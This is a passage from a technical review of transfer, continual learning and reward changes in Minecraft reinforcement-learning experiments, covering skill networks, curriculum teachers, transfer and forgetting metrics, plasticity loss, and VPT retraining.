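where $r$ is the reward and $b$ is a small constant that weakens connections when no reward comes. A turn at the first junction can therefore receive credit for a reward many steps later, without the agent having to estimate a value for every stretch of corridor in between. Averaged over six runs, the combined agent scored higher than a DQN alone. The text describes DQN as the only baseline in Malmo, although the caption to the results also lists A2C, another model-free method.

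The study matters for reward changes because, when the goal moves, an agent that cannot tell the left branch from the right may fail for reasons unrelated to adaptation. An experimenter should first check that the agent can learn each goal position separately.

*Successor Features for Minecraft*, an undated project at the Technion in Haifa, is closer to what the theory requires. It combined successor features with a DQN and tested the combination in Malmo on tasks that share a domain but have different reward functions. The project's summary reports efficient transfer but gives no scores or learning times, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

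### Carrying a skill into a new room

To carry over skills, Tessler and colleagues trained separate networks, which they call deep skill networks, on five small tasks: leaving a room with identical walls, leaving a room with obstacles, picking up a block, breaking one and placing one. Each network is a DQN that takes the last four frames as input and selects one of six actions: move forward, rotate 30 degrees left or right, break, pick up and place. The agent receives a small penalty for every step until it reaches the goal. After some tuning, the networks succeeded almost every time on the tasks they were trained on.

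A controller, which is another DQN, then learns when to use these skills. It has one output for each basic action and one for each skill. If it picks a basic action, the agent carries out that action for one step. If it picks a skill, the skill network chooses the agent's actions until the skill finishes, and then the controller picks again.

Ordinary Q-learning assumes that every choice lasts one step, so Tessler and colleagues changed the target that the controller learns from. For a skill that starts at time $t$ and runs for $k$ steps, the target is

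$$y_t = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \gamma^{j} r_{t+j} + \gamma^{k} \max_{\sigma'} Q(s_{t+k}, \sigma')$$

The sum is the discounted reward that the agent collects while the skill runs. The last term is the discounted value of the best next choice $\sigma'$, a skill or a basic action, from the state where the skill ended. This term is zero if the episode ends there. Suppose a skill takes three steps with a reward of $-0.1$ each, the best next choice is worth 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The discounted rewards add up to $-0.271$, the next choice is worth $0.9^3 = 0.729$ after discounting, and the target is 0.458.

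The replay buffer stores each use of a skill as one record containing the starting state, the skill, the reward collected on the way and the final state. A long walk to a door therefore counts as a single decision, and the value of the door reaches the starting point in one update instead of moving back one step at a time. Skills also help exploration, because an agent that picks a skill at random may cross a room, while one that picks basic actions at random tends to stay near where it began.

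The first test was a world of two rooms in a row. The controller could use the basic movements and one skill, leaving a room with identical walls. The first room's exit looked different from the exit in training, but the goal in the second room looked the same.

| Agent in the two-room world | Success |
|---|---|
| DQN, trained from scratch for 39 epochs | 50% |
| The skill alone, with no training in this world | 67.65% |
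| Controller with the skill, after one epoch | 73.08% |
| Controller with the skill, after 39 epochs | 76% |

The skill alone beat a DQN trained in the two rooms for 39 epochs, which surprised Tessler and colleagues. Learning when to use the skill added only eight points, so most of the advantage over the DQN came from the skill itself. The DQN got stuck partly because the identical walls made its location hard to determine.

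However, the comparison gives the skill an advantage, because the 39 epochs exclude the skill network's earlier training in its own room and the DQN had no such training. A fairer baseline would have been a DQN that started with the skill's weights and kept training in the two rooms. It would have begun at about 68% and might have matched the controller.

The success of the untrained skill also depends on how similar the two tasks are. The layout and the look of the first exit changed, but both tasks reward the agent for reaching an exit. If the experimenter had moved the reward to a corner of the first room, the same skill would have led the agent away from it. The agent also has no world model with which to find that corner, only networks that map images to the values of actions.

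The study may not have used Malmo. Tessler and colleagues refer only to "the standard Minecraft emulator", and the first version of their paper dates from April 2016, three months before Malmo's public release. Some researchers already had access through the private preview, so the date does not rule Malmo out. Each step took about 400 milliseconds in their set-up, eight times as long as a normal Malmo tick, and they compensated by updating the network more often between steps.

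### Fitting several skills into one network

An agent that keeps a separate network for every skill needs more memory with each one it learns. Tessler and colleagues therefore also trained one network to imitate several, a method called distillation. The original skill network is the teacher and the new network is the student. For each state, the student tries to make this error small:

$$\left\lVert \text{softmax}_{\tau}(Q_T(s)) - Q_S(s) \right\rVert^2$$

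$Q_T$ and $Q_S$ are the teacher's and the student's outputs for all the actions. The softmax function turns the teacher's outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how much the best action stands out. If the teacher's outputs for two actions are 1.0 and 0.9, a temperature of 1 gives nearly equal values of 0.52 and 0.48, while a temperature of 0.1 gives 0.73 and 0.27. The student has a separate output layer for each skill, and the skills share all its other layers.

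| Skill | Original network | Student, $\tau = 0.1$ | Student, $\tau = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the room with obstacles | 94.6% | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| Pick up | 100% | 99.6% | 83.3% |
| Break | 100% | 78.5% | 73.0% |
| Place | 100% | 78.5% | 73.0% |

Distillation saved memory but made three of the four skills clearly worse. Tessler and colleagues then used the skills in a harder world with three rooms. The agent had to get around obstacles in the first room, pick up a block and break a door in the second, and place the block in the third. Until it had done all of this, it received only a penalty for each step.

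Tessler and colleagues ran each version of the controller five times. With separate skill networks, it succeeded in 85% of attempts, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Training it with double DQN, a variant that reduces overestimates of value, raised this to 91%, and replacing the separate skills with the distilled network gave 94%, both with a standard deviation of 4 points. A double DQN without skills solved the task only when they gave it extra rewards of its own, and it then needed so much more training that they left the result out.

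The difference between 91% and 94% is too small to show that distillation helped. The more interesting result is that weaker skills did no harm. If the agent had run each distilled skill once and the failures had been independent, it would have finished all three rooms only about half the time. The controller must have made up for the failures, presumably by calling a skill again or taking single steps itself.

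The controller's choices during training support this. Around epoch 50 it began to use skills more often, and its reward rose. After epoch 93 it used them less, and in the end they made up about 20% of its choices. Tessler and colleagues explain that the skills were learned in rooms slightly different from the new ones and did not quite fit, so the agent refined its behaviour with basic actions. Skills seem to have helped the agent most in reaching its first successes.

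Layers shared among skills may not learn anything common to those skills. Earlier networks that learned several Atari games from single-game teachers kept separate internal representations for the different games. Liu, Dogan and Hofmann (2016), in *Decoding multitask DQN in the world of Minecraft*, suspected that this was because the games were too different. They designed a new set of Minecraft tasks with features in common and trained a single DQN on all of them. This network shared representations between related tasks, and this did not reduce its performance.

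Liu, Dogan and Hofmann present this as a stepping stone to lifelong learning. The network learned its tasks together, and a shared representation of a room or a block would help with a new task only if that task depends on the same features. A separate test, with a task the network has not seen, is needed to show whether the representation speeds up learning after a change of reward.

### New instructions in the same rooms

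Hierarchical skills can also work when the world stays the same and an instruction sets the agent's task. In *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017) used Malmo to build two adjoining rooms with coloured blocks in one of them. Each two-word instruction combines one of four skills (find, get, put or stack) with one of six colours, which makes 24 tasks. The agent gets a reward of 1 for carrying out the instruction.

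All 24 tasks have the same rooms, actions and block behavior, although the blocks start in random places. The tasks differ in when an episode ends, because any reward ends it. For example, reaching a blue block ends the episode in "find blue" but not in "get blue". Malmo's quit handlers can also make episodes end under different conditions in different tasks.

The agent learns the skills in stages, starting with "find". At each later stage $k$ it has a task $g$ and the complete policy from the stage before, $\pi_{k-1}$, which it can instruct but not change. A switch $e$ decides who acts:

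$$\pi_k(a \mid s, g) = \begin{cases} \pi_{k-1}(a \mid s, g') & \text{if } e = 0 \\ \pi_k^{\text{aug}}(a \mid s, g) & \text{if } e = 1 \end{cases}$$

When $e = 0$, the agent passes a simpler instruction $g'$ to its older policy. When $e = 1$, it picks a basic action using a new policy, $\pi_k^{\text{aug}}$, that it is still learning. To stack two blue blocks, the top policy might issue the instruction "get blue", which the older policy carries out by issuing "find blue" and then picking the block up.

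Two additions speed up the learning. The agent keeps statistics on which choices followed which in successful episodes and favours the same order later, so it learns to get a block before putting it down. It also starts each stage by practising only the tasks it already knows. This teaches the new policy to give instructions to the old one before new tasks are introduced.

Shu and colleagues compared this agent with a flat policy, a single network that maps the picture and the instruction directly to an action. It started from the same "find" policy, so it had the earlier practice that the DQN in the two-room world lacked. While learning "get", the hierarchical agent converged within 22,000 episodes, by which point the flat policy still had an average reward below 0.8 out of 1. On the full set of tasks, the flat policy had not reached a decent level after four days.

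Two further tests changed the environment but kept the same instructions. In the first, the agents learned "get" with only one block present and then had to pick out the right block among several. The hierarchical agent succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 29% for the flat policy. With a single block, colour doesn't affect the reward, so training doesn't teach a network to use it. The flat policy may well have lost its initial understanding of colour, which the hierarchical agent could not lose because its "find" policy stayed frozen.

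In the second test, Shu and colleagues removed the wall between the two rooms.

| Task | Hierarchical, two rooms | Hierarchical, one big room | Flat, two rooms | Flat, one big room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 99.5% | 72.3% | 98.0% | 51.5% |
| Get | 97.0% | 64.8% | 96.5% | 45.0% |
| Put | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stack | 95.5% | 61.3% | – | – |

"Put" was unaffected, as expected, because a single action can complete it. Both agents got much worse at the other three tasks, which involve walking to a block. Removing one wall lowered the hierarchical agent's scores on these by 27 to 34 points, and the other agent lost more. Shu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to persistence, since the higher-level policy repeats its instruction if "find" fails to reach the block. Repeating the instruction helps the agent, but doesn't mean it has learned how a larger room works.

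The experiment shows that frozen skills help an agent learn new tasks that build on old ones, but not what happens when the agent gets a reward that no instruction can express. A person also chose the order of the skills, and "find, get, put, stack" is helpful because each task uses earlier ones.

### The same reward in larger mazes

In *Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning*, Matiisen, Oliver and colleagues (2017) kept the reward constant in a Malmo experiment and changed the layout. The agent gained 1,000 points for touching a target block, and lost 0.1 for each move and 1,000 for dying in lava or running out of time. The simplest task was a single room with the target in it. The second had two rooms separated by lava with a bridge across it, and the third had two rooms separated by a wall with a doorway. The last two tasks combined these obstacles in three and then four rooms. The time limit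 was 30 seconds for the first task and 45 seconds for the others.

The agent was model-free and kept one policy network as it moved from task to task. A second program, the teacher, selected the mix of tasks for training. It estimated how fast the agent's score on each task was changing and usually picked the task with the fastest change, up or down. A rising score meant that the agent was learning, while a falling score meant that it was forgetting and needed more practice. A flat score meant that the task was either mastered or still too hard, so the teacher mostly skipped it, apart from an occasional random choice.

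An agent trained only on the four-room maze made no progress, because an agent that moves at random almost never gets through four rooms. Training on an equal mix of all five tasks was slow. A schedule of two million steps that Matiisen and colleagues tuned by hand brought the agent to an acceptable level, and the automatic teacher did about as well. The trained policy also handled different numbers of rooms, as long as the types of obstacles stayed the same.

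These averages come from three runs and are probably too favourable. In the single room, the agent found it could circle backwards and still earn nearly the full reward. Each move lost 0.1 points, so a thousand wasted moves took away only a tenth of the target's reward. Matiisen and colleagues added a penalty for moving backwards, which solved the problem in most cases, but they still had to discard some failed runs. The published results cover only the successful runs, so they don't show how often training succeeds.

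The mazes grew, but the agent's goal stayed the same, and crossing a bridge was as useful in the fifth task as in the second. Under these conditions, a policy can transfer well without containing any knowledge that would help with a different goal. Tessler's and Shu's hierarchical agents protect a skill by freezing it, while Matiisen's agent keeps everything in one changeable network and relies on the teacher to detect when an old task needs more practice.

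### Carrying over a model of objects

None of these agents learned to predict the effects of its actions. *Autonomous Learning of Object-Centric Abstractions for High-Level Planning* (James, Rosman and Konidaris, 2022) came closest to transferring that kind of knowledge. Its agent learns to describe its surroundings as objects, groups them by type, and gives the description to a planner. The researchers tested the agent first in a two-dimensional crafting game and then in a series of Minecraft tasks, where it learned the object types directly from pixels.

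A planner of this sort uses whole skills instead of single steps, so it needs a description of when each skill can be used and what it changes. For example, one description might be that the agent can open a closed door when standing in front of it, and that the door is open afterwards. This applies to every door in every room, so it is more general than the table of 44 entries for the lava causeway. Both the description and the table stay true when the reward changes.

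According to James and colleagues, the agent can immediately apply its description to any task with the same types of object, and it then needs fewer samples to learn a model of the new task. It still has to learn part of that model. For example, an agent that knew what doors do would still have to find out where they are in a new building.

This is transfer of dynamics at a high level of description. *Learning Abstract and Transferable Representations for Planning* (2022), which sets out a similar framework, notes that a description that is too abstract may leave out something necessary, while one that preserves every detail makes planning infeasible. A change of reward can expose an omission. Suppose an agent treats gold and iron blocks as the same type of object because its tasks never required it to tell them apart. If gold then starts to give a reward and iron does not, the agent's planner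 cannot represent the new goal. A value-equivalent model can fail in the same way.

### What changed and what carried over

The table leaves out dynamics because these experiments did not set out to change Minecraft's rules. Only the double T-maze and the successor-feature project kept the same world and changed how much reward each goal gave. Neither compared an agent that learns a world model with one that does not.

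| Study | What changed between tasks | What the agent carried over | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues | Position of the goal and of the block that marks it | An evolved controller that can change its own connections | High average reward although the goal moved twice per trial; no rival method in Malmo |
| Ladosz and colleagues | Nothing | Nothing | Combined agent learned a maze with look-alike corridors better than a DQN |
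| *Successor Features for Minecraft* | Reward | Successor features | Efficient transfer, without figures |
| Tessler and colleagues | Goal, layout and appearance | Skills, in separate networks or one distilled network | 76% against 50% for a DQN in two rooms; 85% to 94% in three rooms, where double DQN failed |
| Liu, Dogan and Hofmann | Tasks with features in common, learned together | Shared representations | Sharing did not reduce performance |
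| Shu and colleagues | Reward and ending, set by an instruction; extra blocks and a missing wall in later tests | Frozen policies for earlier skills | Faster learning than a flat policy; 94% against 29% with extra blocks |
| Matiisen and colleagues | Layout, obstacles and time limit | The whole policy network | Agent learned a four-room maze that direct training could not teach it |
| James and colleagues | Tasks that share types of object | Object types and a description for planning | Fewer samples needed to learn a model of a new task |

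## Long sequences of tasks: measuring retention and transfer

Most of the Minecraft studies above train an agent on some tasks and then test it on a new one. With a longer sequence, an experimenter can also test whether the agent can still do its first task at the end, and whether it learns its tenth task as easily as its second. These two questions need separate measures, and every measure depends on how the experimenter sets up the sequence.

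### Five measures from one table

Suppose a Minecraft cave has a gold block and an emerald block in its east tunnel and a diamond block in its west tunnel. In each of three tasks, the agent gets a reward for touching a different block. Its observation includes the name of the currently rewarded block, so a single policy could in principle handle all three tasks. The agent trains for 100,000 steps on each task, first gold, then diamond, then emerald. Every 50,000 steps, the experimenter pauses training and tests the agent on all three. Two other agents start untrained and train for 100,000 steps each, one only on diamond and the other only on emerald. The scores below are invented and give the percentage of successful episodes.

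| Steps so far | Gold | Diamond | Emerald | Fresh agent, diamond | Fresh agent, emerald |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| 50,000 | 60 | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| 100,000 (gold ends) | 80 | 20 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 150,000 | 60 | 70 | 20 | 40 | – |
| 200,000 (diamond ends) | 50 | 90 | 30 | 90 | 10 |
| 250,000 | 70 | 60 | 50 | – | 60 |
| 300,000 (emerald ends) | 90 | 50 | 80 | – | 90 |

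Jumpstart is the agent's score on a task before it has practised that task. Rusu and colleagues use the raw score, but subtracting the fresh agent's starting score makes it easier to interpret. The agent starts diamond at 20%, a jumpstart of 10 points, and emerald at 30%, a jumpstart of 20 points.

Time to threshold is the number of steps an agent needs on a task to reach a chosen score. With a threshold of 60% and linear interpolation between tests, the previously trained agent needs 40,000 steps on diamond, while the fresh agent needs 70,000. On emerald, the previously trained agent needs about 67,000 and the fresh agent 50,000. Earlier training therefore sped up learning on diamond but slowed it on emerald, even though emerald had the larger jumpstart.

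Forward transfer takes in the whole period of training on a task. Pan and colleagues give the version that common benchmarks use:

$$FT = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}^{b}}{1 - \text{AUC}^{b}}$$

AUC, the area under the learning curve, is the agent's average score while it trains on the task, and $\text{AUC}^b$ is the same average for the fresh agent. For diamond, AUC is 0.625 and $\text{AUC}^b$ is 0.45, so forward transfer is 0.32. For emerald, AUC is 0.525 and $\text{AUC}^b$ is 0.55, so forward transfer is −0.06.

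Backward transfer is the final score on an earlier task minus the score right after training on it. The agent gains 10 points on gold and loses 40 on diamond, so its average backward transfer is −15. Pan and colleagues' definition of forgetting counts only losses, so gold contributes 0 and diamond 40, for an average of 20. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lets gains offset losses, which gives the same agent a forgetting score of 15.

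None of these retention measures reflects the agent's drop to 50% on gold while it was learning diamond. Meinert and colleagues describe a related effect, the "stability gap", in which scores on old tasks drop sharply when the agent switches tasks and then partly recover. They recommend testing throughout each transition instead of only at the end of each task.

### How the set-up can reverse the result

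In the example, training on diamond lowered the gold score by 30 points and training on emerald raised it by 40, perhaps because gold and emerald share a tunnel. If emerald came before diamond and each block of training had the same effect, the gold score would rise from 80% to the maximum of 100%, then fall to 70%. Its backward transfer would change from +10 to −10 with the same agent and tasks.

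Task order also affects results in real experiments. Kessler, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2022), in *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained DreamerV2 on tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack. It solved a river crossing with monsters more often when it had first trained on easier tasks with rooms and rivers than when it had trained only on that crossing. Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, tried several sequences so that their results would not depend on one favourable order.

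The training budget can change the sign of forward transfer. If emerald had received only 25,000 steps, the agent would have climbed from 30% to 40% and the fresh agent from 10% to 35%. Forward transfer would have been 0.16 instead of −0.06, because the fresh agent would have had less time to overcome the other agent's head start.

Kessler and colleagues compared DreamerV2 with CLEAR, a model-free method that keeps training on stored experience from old tasks. On three small grid-world tasks with 750,000 steps each, DreamerV2 had an average score of 0.72 and CLEAR 0.03. With ten times as many steps, CLEAR reached 0.64. DreamerV2 learned from less data, but the shorter runs alone might have suggested that CLEAR could not learn the tasks at all. Impala, the method on which CLEAR builds, had a perfect forgetting score of 0 in the shorter runs, but only because it had learned nothing that it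 could forget.

The result also depends on how long the fresh agent has trained. Rusu and colleagues gave agents 10 million steps to adapt to a new variant of an Atari game, but gave agents learning the variant from scratch 200 million. An adapted agent could beat a fresh one trained for 10 million steps and still lose to one trained for 200 million. Only a comparison after equal numbers of steps on the new variant tests whether earlier learning reduces the practice needed. Even that comparison leaves out the steps used for earlier learning, which in the cave totalled 200,000 by the time the emerald task began.

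The formula for forward transfer is also sensitive to the fresh agent's performance. If the method's AUC is 0.05 below the fresh agent's, forward transfer is −0.09 when the fresh agent's AUC is 0.45, but −0.5 when it is 0.9. A weak fresh agent makes the method look better than it is. Kessler and colleagues report a forward transfer of 0.49 for DreamerV2 on the grid-world tasks, but DreamerV2 had difficulty learning those tasks separately, and the standard deviation across runs was 0.83.

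*AhaBench* (2026) avoids some of these problems by holding a later test fixed and varying only the experience before it. It tests language-model agents on puzzles, calculations and a simulated business, and finds that frontier agents are not yet continual learners.

### The same world with a series of rewards

*Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Formulas and Reward Machines* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2021) studies sequences of tasks that differ in which events earn a reward, and in what order. One of its two test worlds is called "Minecraft", but it is a simplified grid world from a 2017 study, not the game.

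A reward machine is a small diagram of progress through a task. For "collect wood, then reach the workbench", it has three states: no wood yet, wood collected, and finished. Collecting wood moves the machine to its second state but gives no reward. Reaching the workbench after that finishes the task and gives a reward of 1, while reaching it without wood has no effect. The reward depends on the past, like Malmo's once-only rewards, but an agent that knows the machine's state knows whether it has already collected wood.

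The agent keeps a separate set of Q-values for every state of the machine. A single step can update all of them, because the agent can work out what that step would have earned in each state. When a new task arrives, the agent splits it into parts it already knows and combines their Q-values as a starting point. For "A and B", averaging the two sets worked best. For "A or B", it was best to use whichever set gave the higher value from the current position. For "A then B", copying the values for A worked best, since the agent has to complete A first.

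In the Minecraft grid world, the agent learned ten tasks, two at a time, with 400,000 steps for each pair. After the first pair, it learned faster than agents that also used reward machines but had no earlier knowledge. It had no advantage on the first pair, when there was nothing to transfer, which makes it more likely that transfer produced the later gains. Even the least suitable ways of combining Q-values beat the standard reward-machine method.

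Zheng and colleagues measured how many steps the agent took to complete its current tasks, which measures learning speed but not retention. Their design should help retention, because the old Q-values stay in memory and later steps can keep improving them, but the memory required grows with every new sub-task. As with Malmo's quit handlers, the tasks differ in their endings as well as their rewards, because an episode stops when the machine reaches its final state.

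Liu, Fu and colleagues measured both learning and retention in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025). Their benchmark, Continual Bench, has six tasks for a simulated robot arm, including opening a door, pressing a button and unplugging a peg. An earlier benchmark, Continual World, presents such tasks one at a time and puts the current object's position in the same slot of the observation. Because a door handle moves in an arc and a drawer handle moves in a straight line, the same observation and action can have different results, and no world model can predict both unless it is told which task is running. Liu and colleagues put all six objects in one scene, arranged in a circle, so that a single set of dynamics covers every task. Only the reward and the starting conditions change between tasks. They ordered the tasks so that consecutive ones were as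 far apart in space as possible, which makes forgetting more likely.

Their own agent, the Online Agent, predicts the change in state, $y$, as a weighted sum of fixed random features $\phi$ of the state and action:

$$y \approx \phi(s,a)^{\top} W, \qquad W = \left(\sum_t \phi_t \phi_t^{\top} + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I\right)^{-1} \sum_t \phi_t\, y_t^{\top}$$

The constant $\lambda$ limits the size of the weights. The two sums run over every step the agent has taken, so new experience adds to the old without replacing it, and the agent doesn't have to store the steps themselves. To save computing time, it recalculates only the weights of the few features that are active in the latest step. It then plans with the model and the current reward function, which the experimenters supply.

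In the table below, final success is the average over all six tasks at the end of the sequence. Regret is how far the agent fell short of perfect success on its current task, averaged over training. Both are percentages.

| Agent | Final success | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free, no protection | 0.7 | 67.7 |
| Model-free, penalty for changing important weights (EWC) | 31.5 | 77.4 |
| Model-free, separate weights for each task (PackNet) | 41.7 | 78.5 |
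| Model-free, all old data kept | 41.5 | 77.6 |
| Deep world model, no protection | 24.9 | 37.7 |
| Deep world model, limited store of old data | 61.8 | 30.8 |
| Deep world model, all old data kept | 73.1 | 31.0 |
| Online Agent | 72.9 | 27.6 |

Sharing a world model across tasks does not guarantee retention. The unprotected world model supported good performance on each task during training on that task, but failed on it as soon as the next task began. The physics had not changed, so one correct model would have served all six tasks, but the network lost what it had learned about places the arm no longer visited.

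Among the model-free agents, protection against forgetting raised both final success and regret. Plain fine-tuning forgot the most but learned the current task best. Even keeping all the old data left final success at only 41.5%, so forgetting was not these agents' only problem. The comparison somewhat favours the planners, because only they can use the supplied reward function directly.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

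Many benchmarks change the dynamics along with the reward. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes results on Meta-World, the collection of robot-arm tasks that supplied both Continual World and Continual Bench. These are the results for one sequence, averaged over ten runs, with scores between 0 and 1:

| Method | Final average | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
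|---|---|---|---|
| New network for each task (the baseline) | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0 |
| One network, trained on throughout | 0.07 | 0.48 | −0.29 |
| PackNet | 0.70 | 0 | −0.11 |
| ProgressiveNet | 0.76 | 0 | −0.06 |
| CompoNet | 0.80 | 0 | −0.01 |

The top two methods finish with almost the same score but fail in different ways. Adding forgetting back to the final average roughly estimates how well each method did on a task just after training on it. The estimate is 0.89 for the method that starts a new network each time and 0.55 for the single network. The first method learned nearly every task but retained almost none, while the single network forgot less, partly because it had learned less.

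Poor learning on late tasks can be a sign of loss of plasticity, a decline in a network's ability to learn after long training. Lillo and Cheney list several possible contributors, including neurons that stop responding, weights that grow too large and gradients that shrink, and say that no single mechanism fully explains the problem. *AltNet* (2025) notes that because the cause is unknown, researchers have to use performance as a proxy for plasticity.

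Performance is only a rough measure of an agent's ability to learn. The single network's forward transfer of −0.29 is consistent with loss of plasticity, but the network may also have explored the wrong places because of its old policy. An experimenter could separate these explanations by training the old network and a fresh one on the same recorded steps. If the old network still learns more slowly, exploration does not explain the difference. The experimenter could also introduce the same new task at later and later points in the sequence and see whether the agent takes longer to learn it each time.

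Meinert and colleagues describe another case that looks like forgetting, in which an agent may retain its old policy but fail because it cannot tell that the policy applies again. This is especially a risk when only the reward changes, because the world looks the same before and after.

Loss of plasticity is more serious under some conditions than others. *MEAL* (2025) trained cooperating agents on the same ten tasks repeatedly, for more than ten billion steps. Learning got worse and more neurons became inactive, but the loss of plasticity was smaller than in earlier studies, possibly because each task had its own output layer. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) argues that abrupt task switches make the problem look worse than it often is in practice, and finds that blending one task into the next reduces it. An experimenter could try this in Malmo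 by gradually shifting the weights on two reward channels.

Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added noise to three simulated control tasks and found that plasticity loss was most pronounced early in training. In the hardest noisy settings, unstable value updates, rather than plasticity loss, became the main cause of failure. Poor scores late in a task sequence in a noisy world like Minecraft could therefore have a cause unrelated to the sequence's length.

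### What replay, separate modules and a shared world model do

Replay protects performance on old tasks by mixing stored experience into later training. According to Meinert and colleagues, CLEAR retained its earlier performance while cycling through several tasks, and it learned a new task at about the same rate no matter how late it was introduced. These results are unusually direct evidence of both retention and plasticity, but they cover only a small family of tasks.

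A replay buffer has limited room, so the agent must choose what to keep. Kessler and colleagues got the most reliable results from reservoir sampling, which gives every episode so far an equal chance of being in the buffer. Once the buffer is full with $n$ episodes, the agent stores the $t$-th episode with probability $n/t$ and discards an old one to make room. This method works poorly when the agent trains on some tasks for much longer than others. After 400,000 steps on one task and 2.4 million on another, only about a seventh of the experience came from the first task, and the agent forgot it. A larger buffer prevented forgetting but made difficult new tasks harder to learn.

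Old experience can also interfere with learning when the reward changes, as in the LoCA experiments. Kessler and colleagues saw the same problem when they moved the goal in a four-room grid world. CORe3, a method from Meinert and colleagues, partly avoids it. The agent learns a model of each reward and uses it to label current experience with the reward it would have earned under earlier objectives. The agent can then keep practising old tasks without old data, but it needs to know when the task has changed.

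Separate modules give each task its own weights. If the agent knows which task it faces, freezing those weights reduces forgetting to exactly 0, as in the bottom three rows of the Meta-World table. Freezing also rules out positive backward transfer, because later learning cannot improve a frozen module. A module can still be slow to learn its own task, and forward transfer was slightly negative for all three methods. PackNet divides a fixed-size network among tasks and eventually runs out of free weights, while methods that add modules need more memory as the sequence grows.

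If the agent is not told which task it faces, it has to select a module itself. In *Lifelong Learning using Eigentasks*, Raghavan, Hostetler and colleagues (2020) paired each skill with a network that learns what the skill's situations look like. The agent explores a new task with the skill whose situations resemble it most. This produced a jumpstart in most of the small StarCraft 2 games they tried, and in one the agent scored 1.5 times as much as an agent trained only on that game, with a tenth of the experience. Selection by appearance would fail in the cave, though, if the observation did not indicate which block was rewarded, because gold and diamond episodes would look alike.

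Lillo and Cheney's agent keeps an archive of about 256 competent but different policies for each task, instead of just one. When a task arrives, the agent briefly tries a varied selection of these policies and continues from the most promising. It recovered faster on returning tasks than methods that preserve a single policy. The best policy for an old task was often not the best starting point for a new one, so an agent can retain an old skill perfectly and still be poorly prepared to learn a new one.

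A shared world model stays valid when only the reward changes, but it still needs replay or an update rule like the Online Agent's to prevent forgetting. When the dynamics conflict between tasks, as with the door and the drawer, the model also needs a way to identify which task it is in. A shared model can speed up learning when tasks look alike. Kessler and colleagues suggest that this similarity helped DreamerV2 transfer knowledge between their grid-world tasks, because its model could learn to reconstruct images of a new task sooner than it would have from scratch.

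### How little of this comes from Malmo

None of the sequence experiments in this section used Malmo. Pan and colleagues list no Minecraft suite in their survey's table of continual-learning benchmarks. Meinert and colleagues include MineRL and MineDojo in their table, but rate neither as testing stability and plasticity, and do not list Malmo. Tessler and colleagues present their Minecraft work as lifelong learning, but they mainly test the reuse of skills and may not have used Malmo.

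The closest Malmo studies are Shu's four-stage agent and Matiisen's mazes, which prevent or repair forgetting instead of measuring it over a fixed sequence of tasks. No known Malmo study reports forgetting across several changes to the reward alone, though one may exist.

Minecraft agents can forget what they have learned even within a single task whose reward doesn't change. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020) describes agents that learned first from human play and then through reinforcement learning. They got better at the early steps of a long task but worse at the later ones, which they seldom reached and so seldom practised. The researchers added CLEAR to counter this forgetting.

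Malmo's slow speed is probably one reason for the gap. Kessler's comparison on three grid-world tasks used 20 runs per method. At Malmo's normal 20 steps per second, one copy of the game would need 26 days to complete the 20 runs for each method, and 260 days for the runs with ten times the budget.

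## Retraining a trained agent on a new reward

When the reward changes, an agent that already plays Minecraft well has more skills to reuse than one that has learned a single maze, but also more old behaviour that could interfere. Researchers can study both effects with a 2022 model that learned the game from videos of people playing.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, wanted to use online videos of Minecraft, but the videos did not show which keys the players had pressed. They paid people to play for about 2,000 hours and recorded their keyboard and mouse input. With these recordings they trained a network to infer each action from the frames before and after it, then used the network to label 70,000 hours of video. The main model, VPT, learned to imitate the players in these labeled videos. Extra training on videos of the first minutes of a game produced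 an "early-game model", which was better at collecting wood and crafting.

Baker and colleagues next used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. An agent that started from the early-game model made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of ten-minute episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made the diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. An agent that started from random weights never learned to collect logs reliably. Collecting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and an agent that attacks at random half the time would do that about once in a billion billion attempts.

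So a pretrained agent can follow a new reward, but this one needed protection against forgetting. Baker and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy:

$$\rho \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid s)}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which is 0 when they are identical. The penalty's strength, $\rho$, started at 0.2 and fell to about 0.03 over about 4,000 rounds of training, so the new reward gradually gained influence. Without the penalty, the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. It had probably lost later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, before they could earn any reward.

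### Three new rewards for the same model

OpenAI published VPT's code and weights, and a small research team later retrained the model on three different rewards. The first was for survival and exploration:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Staying alive | 0.0002 per step |
| Entering a new patch of 4 by 4 blocks | 2 |
| Entering a new biome (a type of landscape, such as desert) | 100 |
| Taking $x$ points of damage | $-2x$ |
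| Dying | −300 |

The team started from the agent that Baker and colleagues had trained to make diamond pickaxes. Agents die more often at night and then restart by day, so most ordinary training would have taken place in daylight. The team therefore started 70% of episodes at night.

After this training, the agent explored new areas, avoided monsters, drowning and falls, and behaved differently by day and by night. The team considered it clearly better than the original agent at crossing terrain and avoiding monsters.

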